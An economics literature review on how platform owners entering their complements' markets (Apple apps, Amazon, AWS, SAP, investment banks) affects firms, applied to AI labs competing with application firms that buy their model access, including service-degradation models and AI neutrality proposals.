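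Although Apple's products were free, developers' prices rose by 42 cents on average, mostly because free apps began to charge. Leyden suggests that Apple took the users who cared most about price and left developers with those willing to pay. Prices rose by 59 cents where Apple had built the feature into the operating system and by five cents where it had released a separate app. Leyden attributes the gap to the fact that developers cannot avoid competing with something every user already has.

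The price result should be treated with more caution than the fall in new apps. According to Leyden's appendix, every camera, note-taking and developer-tool app in the sample was free in the nine months before Apple's entries of September 2017. Over the next nine months, the share recorded as free averaged 39% for camera apps, 41% for note-taking apps and 31% for developer tools. In the five markets Apple entered in 2016, the sample contains no paid apps before or after entry. So many developers are unlikely to have started charging in the same few months. A change in how the data supplier recorded prices could produce the same pattern, and it would look like an effect of Apple's entry if paid apps were more common on the App Store than on Google Play.

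Those September 2017 entries were all built-in features, and Leyden notes that a few markets account for most of the price rise. In two markets where Apple added built-in features later, music in 2019 and walkie-talkie apps in 2018, the average price was the same before and after. The finding that built-in features have much larger price effects may therefore be wrong. The classification of entries into the two types is also somewhat uncertain. Leyden counted 14 separate apps and nine built-in features in the January 2026 draft, but ten and twelve in the July version.

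None of this affects the 22% figure, which depends on the number of apps, not their prices. Leyden also checked several other possible sources of error. One was that developers could have reacted early, because Apple had previewed 18 of the 22 products before release, typically three months ahead. Measuring from the announcement date gave similar results.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies define an affected firm differently. Foerderer and colleagues looked at photography apps as a group, while Wen and Zhu searched app descriptions for the products most likely to face competition from Google. Leyden's results suggest why this matters. After Apple entered a market, apps fairly similar to its product gained users faster, judging by the number of new ratings they received, but the closest competitors seem to have lost out. A study of a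 broad category will include many apps that benefit from the extra attention, and their gains can hide the losses of the few that compete directly.

Broad categories could also explain why Jamison, Tecza and Wang found more new apps after Apple's launches while Leyden found fewer. Leyden's estimate is the better guide for a firm in direct competition, because it uses a narrower market and compares it with the same market on another platform. But broad categories cannot explain why Jamison and Yu found opposite effects for Apple and Google even after sorting apps into clusters.

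The timing of entry also matters. Before a launch, developers who expect it risk wasting work and get none of the publicity that the launch itself brings. Android developers had no warning of Google Photos, while those in Wen and Zhu's study could anticipate entry. However, Jamison, Tecza and Wang note that Wen and Zhu also found less innovation after actual entry, so timing is not the whole explanation.

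Amazon's sellers were in a worse position than most app developers because Amazon sold the identical item. Sellers could then compete only on price and service, and Amazon often made itself the default seller even when others were cheaper. Apps usually differ from the platform owner's version. In Leyden's data, no app came very close to matching Apple's, which helps explain why developers could stay in the market and even charge more. Flashlight apps are an exception because they all do much the same thing, and Wen and Zhu found that developers put less work into the threatened apps.

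Some of the results are compatible. After a platform owner launches a competing app, existing developers may improve their apps while newcomers stay away, so a study that counts updates and one that counts new apps can reach different results and both be right.

### Which launches resemble the labs' products?

The labs' products differ from one another in the same ways these earlier launches did, so no single study applies to all of them.

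| Lab's move | Closest precedent | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist | Apple's separate apps | The lab also supplies the most expensive part of its rivals' products |
| Claude Design | Google Photos | Figma, a competitor, had been due to take part in the launch |
| Claude Cowork plugins and ChatGPT Sites | Apple's built-in features | They reach only people who use that lab's assistant |
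| A launch by one lab that suggests others will follow | Apple's launches as a warning to Android developers | An application firm may already buy from several labs |

The coding tools are separate products that programmers choose, and they differ noticeably from Cursor's editor. Leyden's evidence suggests that existing firms should mostly survive this kind of entry, while fewer new ones start. An important difference is that Apple takes a commission from developers but does not usually supply the main component of their apps, whereas Anthropic does supply it to Cursor. When Claude Code's flat-rate subscriptions were much cheaper than the API for heavy users, Cursor had to compete for those users with a product that cost less than the model access it was buying. None of these studies measures the effect of such pricing.

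Anthropic's Claude Design could help its competitors if it brings new people to design software, as Google Photos seems to have done for photography apps. A small design tool with unusual features is more likely to benefit than Figma or Canva, whose main functions overlap with Claude Design's.

The plugins for Claude Cowork resemble built-in features because they add functions to an assistant that customers already have, as ChatGPT Sites does for ChatGPT users. But Anthropic's legal plugin doesn't affect law firms that don't use Claude, whereas nearly everyone with an up-to-date iPhone receives Apple's new features. An improvement to the underlying model reaches further than a plugin because every firm that builds on the model can use it. It is closer to ARKit, the software Apple released in 2017 that let any developer place virtual objects in a camera view. Such an improvement can destroy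 one product while making many others possible.

The threat of entry may affect more firms than any single launch does. When Anthropic released its finance plugins, a finance start-up that relied on OpenAI had good reason to expect a similar product from OpenAI. OpenAI's terms now cover ChatGPT for Financial Services. Wen and Zhu's results suggest that such a start-up would put slightly less effort into the threatened product and more into its others, unless the threatened product was already popular.

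The Amazon study is most relevant to firms that add little to the model they resell. A start-up whose product is mainly a set of instructions to Claude sells almost the same thing as Anthropic, and would probably struggle to keep its customers if Anthropic copied the product.

### What the studies leave out

Most of these studies measure innovation, prices and the number of products on the platform where the entry took place, and do not track whether firms move to another platform. When Amazon's sellers removed a quarter of their listings relative to other sellers, they may have moved those products to eBay or stopped selling them, and Zhu and Liu's data do not show which. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) is an exception, and found that some developers shifted their effort from Apple's platform to Google's.

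A developer who leaves the App Store loses access to most iPhone users, so it is not surprising that few leave when Apple launches a rival product. Cursor, by contrast, could stop using Claude and still reach all its customers, though some would be annoyed to lose the model. The low rate of departure from app stores is therefore weak evidence of how many firms would leave a lab that competes with them.

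## Which firms leave when their supplier becomes a rival?

App developers who are unhappy with Apple can do little unless they have somewhere else to sell. When Apple launched a rival product in 2017, developers who already sold Android apps moved effort to Google Play, while those who sold only through Apple's store worked harder there. Companies that buy a service from a competitor, as application firms do when they buy model access, can leave more easily. Evidence from retailing and investment banking suggests that some do, often because they worry about what the competitor will learn.

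### Apple's Files app

In September 2017 Apple released Files, an app for finding documents on a phone and in online storage services such as Dropbox. Files came with the new version of the iPhone's operating system. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi used text-comparison software to find the 100 apps in the App Store's Utilities category whose descriptions most resembled that of Files.

They compared these with other Utilities apps using coarsened exact matching, which sorts apps into broad bands on several characteristics and compares each affected app only with unaffected apps in the same bands. The apps had to match throughout the six months before Apple announced Files, which left about 17,900 of the original 44,000.

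Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi then split the developers by whether they already had apps on Google Play before the announcement, and followed both groups until January 2018. The percentages below are relative to similar developers whose apps did not compete with Files.

| Outcome after Apple's entry | Developers on the App Store only | Developers already on both stores |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to competing apps on the App Store | +126% | No clear change |
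| Competing apps still available on the App Store | No clear change | −14% |
| Their other apps still available on the App Store | +7.7% | −9.7% |
| Updates to their apps on Google Play | Not applicable | +83% |
| New apps on Google Play | No clear change | +360% |

The largest percentage increases are from low starting points. Developers who sold only through Apple went from about one update a year per competing app to just over two. The 360% rise means about ten more new Android apps each quarter for every hundred developers on both stores. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on at most 100 competing apps. Allowing for sampling error, the 126% rise could be as low as 23% or as high as 229%, and the 14% fall could be less than 2% or more than 25%.

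The direction of the results makes sense because moving between platforms is hard. iPhone and Android apps use different programming languages and tools, and most developers work in small teams. One developer who sold on both stores told Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi that a firm with only iPhone experience "can't just switch". Developers already on both could easily shift their time to Google Play.

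But developers with apps in both stores put most of their extra Android work into unrelated apps. They updated their Android file apps less than before, even though Apple's Files does not run on Android. They may have expected Google to follow Apple, as it had in most of the cases that Wen and Zhu identified. So these developers were partly leaving a type of product, whereas an application firm that leaves a lab would normally keep its product and change the model behind it.

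Developers also chose whether to sell on one store or two, and the two groups may differ in ways that affect how they respond. This is less of a worry because the results held when Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi compared developers with similar numbers of apps and similar popularity and ratings.

To test whether any large competitor would have had the same effect, the study repeated the analysis for Microsoft's To Do app and a SanDisk storage app, and found no clear response to either. One developer affected by Apple's Files app said Microsoft would have been "just another vendor", while Apple could give its own app features that nobody else could offer.

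The contrast is convincing for updates, because developers who sold only through Apple did nothing unusual after Microsoft's entry. It is weaker for withdrawals. Among developers on both stores, the share of competing apps still available fell by an estimated 6 percentage points after Microsoft's entry, but the margin of error includes both no change and a fall as large as the one after Files. The comparison still suggests that developers react to depending on a competitor as well as to the competition itself.

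### Retailers and Amazon's cloud

Firms buy access to a model API and build it into their own products, so cloud computing is a closer comparison than an app store. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies, including some that compete with Amazon's retail business.

In June 2017, days after Amazon announced it would buy the grocery chain Whole Foods, The Wall Street Journal reported that Walmart was telling some technology suppliers not to use AWS for the software they ran for it. A Walmart spokesperson told Retail Dive that suppliers could choose their own cloud, but that in some cases Walmart would prefer that "our most sensitive data isn't sitting on a competitor's platform".

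Amazon told Fortune (2017) that Walmart was trying to "bully" its suppliers, that many of them were resisting, and that Walmart was wrong to think AWS supported Amazon's retail business. Walmart's demand was awkward for companies such as Snowflake, whose data software ran only on AWS at the time.

Walmart kept its data on its own servers or used Amazon's competitors, such as Microsoft. According to CIO Dive, Walmart said only a small number of its suppliers ran their applications on AWS, so the amount of work at stake may have been modest. The BBC's *Amazon accuses Walmart of bullying in cloud computing clash* cites the Journal's report that other large retailers had made similar requests, but does not name them.

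Target, another big retailer, was less confrontational. In August its spokesperson told Fortune (2017) that it used several cloud companies and would continue to do so, but had changed which ones after a review earlier that year. Target did not say which suppliers it had dropped or why. Fortune noted that Microsoft's and Google's clouds had by then become realistic alternatives for retailers wary of Amazon.

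These reports show that at least one very large customer avoided a supplier because it was a competitor, but not how much work moved. Most of them rest on the same newspaper story and short company statements. Walmart may also have disliked paying a competitor, since AWS earned much of Amazon's profit. That would still be a response to competition, but a promise to protect Walmart's data would not have resolved that objection.

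### Sharing a bank with a rival

Investment banking provides better evidence, because researchers can observe thousands of decisions. A company that sells new shares or bonds hires a bank to find buyers, and the bank learns about the company's plans. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2010) found that companies avoid sharing a bank with other firms in their industry, but only when they compete with those firms.

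The 2008 draft of the study gives three possible reasons for this reluctance. A bank might be too busy to serve two similar clients well, it might help one client take over the other, or it might let confidential information reach a competitor. To tell these apart, Asker and Ljungqvist studied share and bond sales by large American companies between 1975 and 2003.

They first looked at bank mergers, which could leave a company sharing a bank with a competitor without choosing to. When a company's bank merged with one that served another of the three largest firms in the industry, 17 of 18 companies used a different bank for their next share sale. After mergers that created no such overlap, 63% of companies switched, and with no merger about 50% did. The pattern for bond sales was similar but less certain: 12 of 14 companies switched after a merger that created an overlap.

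There were only 18 cases, but the gap remained at about 31 percentage points after Asker and Ljungqvist allowed for the bank's reputation, the strength of the relationship and other differences. Companies also switched more often after these mergers than after others, so the disruption of a merger cannot explain the result.

The next test used deregulation. Before the late 1970s, regulation shielded many American airlines, trucking companies and utilities from competition with one another. In that period, a bank's other large clients in the industry made no clear difference to its chance of winning a company's share sale. After deregulation, serving one of the company's three largest rivals cut that chance by about a third. If overworked banks or takeovers were the reason companies avoided sharing banks, they should have avoided it before deregulation too. The evidence for bonds was again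 weaker.

Companies also valued a bank's knowledge of their competitors, provided that the bank no longer worked for those competitors. A bank that had recently lost a company's major rival as a client was 42% to 132% more likely to win that company's business, depending on how Asker and Ljungqvist defined a lost client. This supports the view that companies feared leaks, since such a bank had useful knowledge but less reason to pass information to the rival.

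A bank's assurances do not always satisfy its clients. In 1987 Citicorp asked its bank, First Boston, to withdraw from a deal for a competitor, Manufacturers Hanover. First Boston denied that it had a conflict of interest, but Citicorp evidently thought the risk was too high. A lab's promise not to train on customers' data may also not reassure a customer, even if the lab keeps that promise.

After deregulation, fees for share sales rose by between 0.52 and 0.91 percentage points of the money raised, or roughly $500,000 to $900,000 on a $100 million sale. Asker and Ljungqvist suggest that companies paid more because their reluctance to share banks with rivals left them fewer acceptable banks to choose from, though selling shares in a newly competitive industry may also take more work.

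Companies spread their business among more banks once they had more choice. From 1987, regulators gradually allowed commercial banks to compete to handle share and bond sales. Asker and Ljungqvist used an index to measure how concentrated each company's business was. The index equals 1 when one bank does everything and 0.5 when two banks share the work equally. For share sales, the average fell from about 0.95 to between 0.62 and 0.70 by the end of 2003. For bonds, it fell further, to between 0.39 and 0.47.

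Buying model access differs from hiring an investment bank in two ways. A bank only serves the client's competitor, while a lab with its own application is the competitor, which should make a customer more cautious. But rival application firms have often shared a lab. Cursor and Windsurf both bought Claude while competing with each other, which suggests that access to a good model outweighed any fear of leaks between them.

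### Software firms and SAP

Some wary firms never start buying from a potential competitor, so a count of departures would miss them. SAP, which sells software for tasks such as accounting and stock control, certifies smaller firms' products as compatible with its own. Certification gives a small firm access to SAP's customers, but the firm may have to reveal how its product works. SAP told partners it could not guarantee that it "won't offer competing solutions".

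*Appropriability Mechanisms and the Platform Partnership Decision* (Huang, Ceccagnoli and colleagues, 2013) followed 1,220 small American software firms between 1996 and 2004. Only 35 of them became platform partners, and none of those left the partnership during the study.

Firms with legal protection for their software, meaning at least one software patent or more registered copyrights than the median firm, joined at about 2.7 times the rate of others. Huang and colleagues report this as a 99.8% increase, but the figure is a difference of 0.998 in natural logarithms, and e^0.998 is about 2.7. Firms with many trademarks, which the researchers treat as a sign of a strong brand and good marketing, joined at about twice the rate of others by the same calculation, though that estimate is less certain.

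Patents and copyrights quadrupled the rate of joining among firms with few trademarks but made almost no difference among firms with many, so either form of protection seems to have been enough. Legal protection also mattered more in fast-growing markets, where SAP had more reason to enter.

Huang and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that firms with patents may just be better firms. They allowed for new products and research publications, and used changes in American patent law that strengthened protection for some kinds of software but not others. The results held, although 35 firms is not many to draw conclusions from.

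The case of AMC Technology, which made call-centre software, shows why protection is valuable. AMC became a certified SAP partner in 1998, and SAP released a competing product in 2005. AMC sued, alleging that SAP's product contained AMC's code, and won a preliminary injunction.

Firms that have joined a supplier's platform can take years to leave. In *Responding to platform owner moves*, Kude and Huber (2024) followed four small partners of a large business-software company they call Alpha for up to 14 years. Only one, which they call Machine, ended its partnership. Machine had built a mobile tool for recording working hours. Alpha's sales staff kept postponing joint sales to customers, and then Alpha released its own version of the tool. Machine still tried to repair the relationship, and left only after Alpha broke up the research division where Machine had its best contacts.

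Another partner, PIM, made software for managing product information. When Alpha bought a company with an overlapping product, PIM responded by trying to win over Alpha's offices in other countries. Some years later, PIM made its software work with a competitor's system. It remained a partner, partly because about 70% of the companies in its home market used Alpha's software.

Four firms are too few to show how common each response is. But Machine and PIM suggest that one competing product may not be enough to make a firm leave, especially when the firm's customers still use the supplier's software.

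### App stores and model APIs compared

Model access differs from an app store in ways that mostly make leaving easier.

| Point of comparison | App store | Model API | Effect on departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm gets | A route to customers it mostly can't reach otherwise | An input to a product it sells itself | More likely |
| Cost of switching | Building the app again with different tools | Connecting another model, then testing and adjusting the product | More likely |
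| What the owner can observe | Sales, prices, customers and the app's code | Prompts, outputs and spending | More likely if the data is sensitive |
| Substitutes | One other large store for phone apps | Several labs and many open-weight models | More likely, unless one model is clearly best |

Whether a supplier provides a route to customers or an input to the product matters most. A lab provides an input, so an application firm that leaves it keeps its customers and its prices, and stops paying the lab's charges.

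Switching models also takes much less work than moving to another phone system. Cursor, for example, lets its users choose a model from a menu. Switching takes more work when a product relies on one model's strengths, because the firm has to rewrite its instructions to the model and check that the new one handles difficult cases equally well.

Some platforms keep firms because users need to be in the same place. Loh and Elsas-Nicolle (2026), in *Platform competition and strategic trade-offs for complementors*, studied what happened when Epic Games opened a PC game store to compete with Steam, the dominant one. Independent developers became more likely to sell through both stores, but makers of multiplayer games became less likely to, because their games need many players in the same place. Most application firms don't have this constraint. For example, two lawyers can use the same legal product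 even if it sends their requests to different models.

It is unclear whether Apple or an AI lab learns more about the firms that build on its platform. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi describe Apple as having almost complete information about a developer's products, prices and customers. A lab doesn't usually see what an application firm charges or who all its users are, but it receives the firm's instructions to the model and the text that users submit, which may include a law firm's case files or a company's unreleased code. Zero data retention reduces the exposure, though the lab still has to process each request.

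Other differences make application firms less likely to leave. Programmers often care which model is behind their editor, whereas shoppers don't care which cloud Walmart uses. If Cursor dropped Claude, some of its users might switch to Claude Code. A firm that left would also no longer depend on its competitor or pay it, but the lab would still sell its rival product, perhaps with a better model than the firm could now offer.

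Using several suppliers also has drawbacks. Abolfathi (2025) found in *Multihoming and single-homing complementors' responses to intensified between-platform competition* that when the video site Twitch gained more exposure, YouTube channels that used several platforms produced less and did worse than those that used only YouTube. Similarly, an application firm that uses four models has to test each new feature on all of them, which is a burden for a small team.

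### Predictions for application firms

Firms that already use several models should be the first to leave a lab that competes with them, because they have done the technical work and can move requests by changing a setting. A firm built entirely on Claude would have to add another model first. In the meantime, it might put more effort into getting good results from Claude, much as App Store developers updated their apps more often after Apple released Files. But adding a model is far easier than learning to write Android apps, so the difference between the two groups of firms should be smaller than it was among app developers, and should shrink over time.

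Most departures will probably be partial. Walmart was mainly concerned about its most sensitive data, PIM added a competitor's system without leaving Alpha, and developers on both app stores kept most of their apps on Apple's. An application firm would probably move confidential work and routine tasks first, and keep the lab's model where it is clearly better. The share of a firm's requests that goes to each supplier would therefore measure movement better than a count of cancelled contracts.

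Firms with a strong brand or legally protected technology should be more willing to stay, because the lab would find them harder to replace. The SAP study also suggests that some unprotected newcomers will avoid the labs from the start. They would add to the use of other models without being counted as departures.

Many of the firms that leave will probably choose another supplier instead of self-hosting. Large companies that wanted to avoid a competitor's bank hired a different bank, and Walmart used Microsoft's cloud as well as its own servers. Self-hosting requires staff and equipment that a small application firm may not have.

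The choice of supplier depends on how many labs have entered the firm's market. Microsoft suited Walmart partly because it was not a major retailer. A legal start-up worried by Anthropic's plugins could similarly turn to OpenAI or Google, at least until they launched legal products of their own. An independent maker of coding tools doesn't have that option, because all three labs sell coding tools. Its easiest alternative is an open-weight model run by a third-party host that doesn't sell a code editor. Coding firms will therefore probably move to open weights sooner than legal or design firms, but even they could avoid a competitor without self-hosting.

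The studies also suggest how to tell whether firms move because of competition. Asker and Ljungqvist found that companies minded sharing a bank only once they competed with its other clients, and developers responded more clearly to Apple than to Microsoft. If competition from the labs drives application firms away, design companies should have reduced their use of Claude more than firms in markets Anthropic had not entered after it launched Claude Design in April 2026. They should also have cut back on Claude more than on other labs' models. If firms moved because of low prices or a general concern for privacy, both groups should have moved at similar rates, and design companies would have had no particular reason to single out Anthropic.

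## What do economic models predict for labs and their customers?

A firm that dislikes buying from a competitor must decide whether leaving is worthwhile. The lab must decide how to treat the firm, since treating it badly may win users for the lab's application but may also lose the firm's business. Economic models of these decisions show which facts matter most, such as how easily a firm can replace the lab's model, but not how often labs mistreat customers.

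### When worse service pays

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, modelled a lab that sells both access to its AI model and its own application. The lab decides how well to serve customers that compete with that application. It can reduce speed, reliability, the amount of text the model accepts or access to features without changing its price, and customers may struggle to prove it.

Users choose between applications on quality and price. In Besanson's main result, the lab gives its rivals worse service than it gives its own application when

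α·m·s_U·[(1 − s_U) + s] > p·ρ·η / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the lab's service, with the rest coming from the firm's own work | 0.6 |
| m | The lab's profit on each user of its own application | 0.5 |
| s_U | Market share of the lab's application | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| p | Fee a rival pays for access to the model | 0.1 |
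| ρ | Probability that a rival builds on the lab's model | 0.8 |
| q | Quality of the service rivals receive, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| η | Percentage fall in ρ when q falls by 1% | Unknown |

With these invented values, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072 and the right side is 0.1 × η. The lab therefore gives rivals worse service only if η is below 0.72, that is, if a 10% cut in service would drive away fewer than about 7% of them.

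To see where the condition comes from, suppose the lab first gives everyone the same level of service, chosen to suit its own application, and then cuts one rival's service slightly. The cut has three effects, each measured per unit of service.

1. Some of the rival's users move to the lab's application, which is worth α·m·s_U·s, or 0.009.
2. The lab saves computing power. It had already improved its own service until a further improvement would cost as much as it earned, so the saving equals α·m·s_U·(1 − s_U), or 0.063.
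3. The rival becomes less likely to keep buying, which costs the lab p·ρ·η/q, or 0.1 × η.

The first two add up to the left side of the condition, and the third is the right side. Besanson's algebra is correct, assuming an improved product takes users from each alternative in proportion to that alternative's market share.

Seven-eighths of the gain in this example comes from saving computing power. If better service cost the lab nothing, the lab would cut a rival's service only if η were below 0.09. A gap in service could therefore arise mainly because the lab saves computing power on customers who matter less to it, even if it has no plan to harm them.

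Real cases are hard to interpret. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a capacity shortage or a change in how people used the model could look the same from outside as a deliberate move.

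### Why the option to leave matters

Good open-weight models raise η because a firm that receives poor service can switch to them. If η rose from 0.36 to 0.72 in the example, with market shares and ρ held fixed, the best level of service for the lab to offer its rivals would rise from about 0.55 to 0.8, the level its own application gets. This could happen without any firm leaving, as long as the lab believed that firms would leave over poor service.

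Few departures could therefore mean that open-weight models are restraining the labs, not that firms have no use for these models. The restraint depends on what firms do after they leave. Besanson's η combines firms that close down, firms that change supplier and firms that move only some of their requests. If a rival closes, some of its users will probably switch to the lab's application, a gain the model leaves out. A lab might therefore welcome a competitor's closure but regret its move to another supplier. Open-weight models restrain the lab because they let a firm leave and stay in business.

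Besanson also treats p as a fixed fee for access, but labs mostly charge by usage. When a rival loses a user, the lab loses what it earned on that user's requests. In the example, a third of the users who leave a rival choose the lab's application. If the rest choose products that don't run on the lab's model, then, ignoring computing costs, giving rivals worse service is profitable only if the lab earns more than three times as much from its own user as from a rival's. At list prices, a business that uses Claude through Cursor brings Anthropic almost as much revenue as one that uses Claude Code at the same price per token. Usage fees therefore give a lab a further reason to treat its customers well.

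The economic model has only one lab, although real firms can choose between several. Besanson argues that many business customers depend on one supplier in practice because they have built their products around a particular AI model's features. But Besanson accepts that the incentive to degrade service is weaker where firms use software that routes requests between models. Competition between labs should weaken that incentive further, unless all labs treat rival applications equally badly.

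Besanson applies the model to actual companies and reports service gaps of 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, on a scale from zero to one. Besanson chose several of the inputs by judgement, so these figures are not measurements, and the paper describes them as a comparison of risks. They also don't follow from the formula. With the paper's own inputs, it cannot produce a gap above about 0.05 for Google, or above 0.15 for OpenAI whatever the market shares. Solving for the service levels themselves gives rivals better service than the lab's own application in both cases. The ranking of companies therefore deserves little weight, though the condition behind it is still useful.

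For coding tools, where Claude Code competes with products built on Claude, Besanson gives no figure and recommends monitoring. As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic was giving Claude Code better service.

In a two-period version of the model, switching becomes more expensive for customers over time. The lab treats everyone equally at first to attract firms, then worsens its service until they would be equally well off leaving. The cost of switching therefore limits how badly a lab can treat its customers.

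### How experience ties a firm to one model

Part of that cost comes from experience, because some of what a firm learns about working with one model is of little use with another. Xu and colleagues include this effect in an economic model, in the November 2026 version of their paper. A firm adapts one lab's model in the first period and can switch to a newcomer's in the second. The more the firm used the first model, the less it costs to keep adapting it. But the first lab may have published technical information and tools that the firm can reuse with the newcomer's model, which makes switching cheaper. Xu and colleagues call this openness.

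If both labs charge the same price in the second period, the firm stays when

k × first-period usage ≥ first-period openness

Here k measures how much each unit of usage reduces the later cost of adapting the same model. If k is 0.1 and usage is 3, the left side is 0.3, so the firm stays when openness is 0.2 and leaves when it is 0.4.

A lab can influence both sides of this comparison. When experience matters little, the lab does best to charge a high price, be fully open and let the firm leave. When experience matters more, the lab does better to restrict openness so that the firm stays. When experience matters a great deal, the lab may also cut its price, because extra usage now makes leaving more expensive later. A low price for model access may therefore be partly a way to keep the customer.

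Xu and colleagues leave self-hosting out of their economic model, but they distinguish between keeping access to an AI model and being able to reuse the experience gained with one. A firm that replaces Claude with Alibaba's Qwen gets weights that nobody can take back, but loses much of the benefit of its experience with Claude. A firm that already uses an open-weight Qwen model through Alibaba's cloud could later run the same model itself and keep most of what it has learned. Firms that expect trouble with a supplier therefore have a reason to start with an open-weight model, even if they don't plan to host it themselves soon.

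In an extension of the economic model, some of the firm's experience with the first lab's AI model carries over to the newcomer's, which makes it harder for the first lab to keep the firm. How much carries over in practice is an open question. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring it by giving similar teams different amounts of practice with one AI model, then comparing what it costs them to adapt that model and a rival's.

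### When a lab and its customer merge

Xu and colleagues also ask what happens if the lab and the firm merge. Such a merger resembles SpaceX's purchase of Cursor more than Anthropic's launch of Claude Code, because Anthropic kept supplying the firms it competed with.

A merged company doesn't charge itself for using the model, so it uses the model more and gains experience faster. But in the main version of the analysis, it can use only its own model. Merging raises welfare when experience is valuable enough to outweigh that loss of choice, and can lower it otherwise. Welfare here means the profits of both labs and the application firm plus the benefit to users.

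In a numerical example from Xu and colleagues, a merger raises the two companies' combined profit if the merged company's first-period experience cuts the later cost of adapting its model by at least 44%. The merger raises welfare only if the saving reaches about 52%. If the saving is between those two figures, the two companies would gain from merging, but users and the rival lab together would lose more than the companies gained.

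Any loss is smaller if the merged company can use a rival's model for some of its work. Cursor still offers models from other labs, so the main version of the economic model probably overstates the harm from its sale. That could change if SpaceX came to prefer its own models for everything.

### What leaving would cost a firm

An application firm has to weigh these switching costs against the harm it would avoid. The invented figures below compare each alternative with staying, for a firm that pays a competing lab $60,000 a month for model access. Lost quality means the profit the firm loses because the new model is worse for its purposes.

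| Option | Usage fees saved per month | Machines, staff and switching work | Lost quality | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival lab's model | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| An open-weight model at a third-party host | $40,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| An open-weight model the firm runs itself | $60,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Self-hosting saves the firm $60,000 a month in fees but adds $120,000 in other costs, so it pays only if it prevents more than $60,000 a month in competitive harm.

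Much of the harm from a lab's competing product remains even if a firm stops using the lab's models. Suppose the lab's entry costs the firm $100,000 a month: $80,000 in lost profit from customers who prefer the lab's product, $12,000 from the risk of losing access or getting worse service, and $8,000 from the risk that the lab will learn from the firm's data. Leaving removes the two risks, but the firm still loses the $80,000 because the lab keeps selling its product.

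The avoidable harm is therefore $20,000 a month. The firm would gain $15,000 a month by moving to a third-party host and $10,000 by moving to a rival lab, but would lose $40,000 by self-hosting. This assumes that each option removes the whole $20,000. Moving to a rival lab would remove less of the harm if that lab seemed likely to enter the same market, which would make the third-party host even more attractive.

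Self-hosting beats the third-party host only if the extra control is worth another $55,000 a month, which it might be to a firm with highly confidential data.

The risk of a cut-off would have to be very high to justify self-hosting. The $12,000 a month in the example equals the expected loss from a 12% chance each year of a cut-off that costs the firm $1.2 million. That chance would have to be 60% to justify the full $60,000 a month. The firm could also reduce the damage more cheaply by testing a second model in advance and switching to it only if the lab withdrew the first.

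Growth doesn't necessarily make self-hosting worthwhile. Suppose $60,000 of the self-hosting bill is for staff who could manage a much larger system, and $30,000 is for machines. If the firm doubles in size, its savings on fees double, but so do its spending on machines and its losses from lower quality, so the net cost stays at $60,000. If the loss from lower quality were only half as large relative to sales, a firm four times the original size would break even. Self-hosting therefore makes most sense for large firms whose work an open-weight model does nearly as well as the lab's model.

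A firm's cheapest alternative also protects it if it stays with the lab. If self-hosting were this firm's only alternative, it would tolerate up to $60,000 a month in avoidable harm before leaving. Because it can move to a third-party host, it would tolerate only $5,000 a month. A lab that understood this would treat the firm better.

### What could persuade firms to stay

A lab that wants to keep these customers has to convince them that it won't take advantage of them later. Intel faced this problem with the firms whose products worked with its processors. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that Intel did not believe it had the capabilities to enter the markets for all these products, so it needed other firms to enter them.

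A company's promise to behave well is weak in this situation because the company can break it after its partners have spent their money. Gawer and Henderson found that Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to make its commitments more believable. A lab could similarly separate the staff who sell model access from those who build applications, and judge the first group on how well its customers do. It could also promise to notify customers before launching a competing product.

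Intel had a strong reason to reassure other firms because it could not make everything itself. Labs may have less reason to do so, since they may believe they can enter many more markets than Intel could. A general-purpose model can help with many kinds of work, and AI coding tools make applications cheaper to build. A lab that reorganised to reassure its customers could also reverse the change when its priorities changed.

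Customers can also take some reassurance from a lab's reliance on their revenue, since the lab has more to lose by driving them away. Besanson expected Anthropic to treat outside firms fairly in the consumer market because about 80% of its revenue came from businesses and API customers. But if Claude Code now brings in most of Anthropic's revenue, as one unconfirmed estimate suggests, Anthropic probably has less reason to treat coding firms fairly.

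Labs could also set up internal barriers that keep customers' prompts, outputs and spending records away from the staff who develop applications. In the illustration, a barrier that the firm fully trusted would remove the $8,000 data risk, but the remaining $12,000 would exceed the $5,000 cost of moving to a third-party host. To keep the firm, the lab would also have to guarantee access, for instance through a contract with a long notice period and substantial compensation if it cut the firm off.

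Data barriers are hard to trust. An outside auditor could check who had opened customer records, but would find it much harder to find out where the idea for a new product came from.

### Rules against discrimination

Legislators could impose such commitments on every lab. In *AI Neutrality*, a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) proposed a rule modelled on American telecommunications law. The rule would bar a company that offers a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on) from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers. It would cover price, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to new versions, and would count the company's own applications as customers.

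Their sample law also contains more specific bans. A lab could not charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once. It could not use non-public business information from a customer's app to compete with that app. When computing power was scarce, it could not favour its own products or those of companies in which it had invested. OpenAI's investment fund, for example, has a stake in the legal start-up Harvey, which gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over its competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a similar case from elsewhere in the industry, in which the Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for advanced chips so that it could serve a partner AI lab.

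The rule would let labs offer different levels of service at different prices but require them to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, May 2026) repeated the main proposal and noted that the European Commission had decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act, which restricts self-preferencing by large platforms, to generative AI. American antitrust law offers little help in the meantime because, as Brookings explains, even a monopolist may often lawfully refuse to deal with a competitor.

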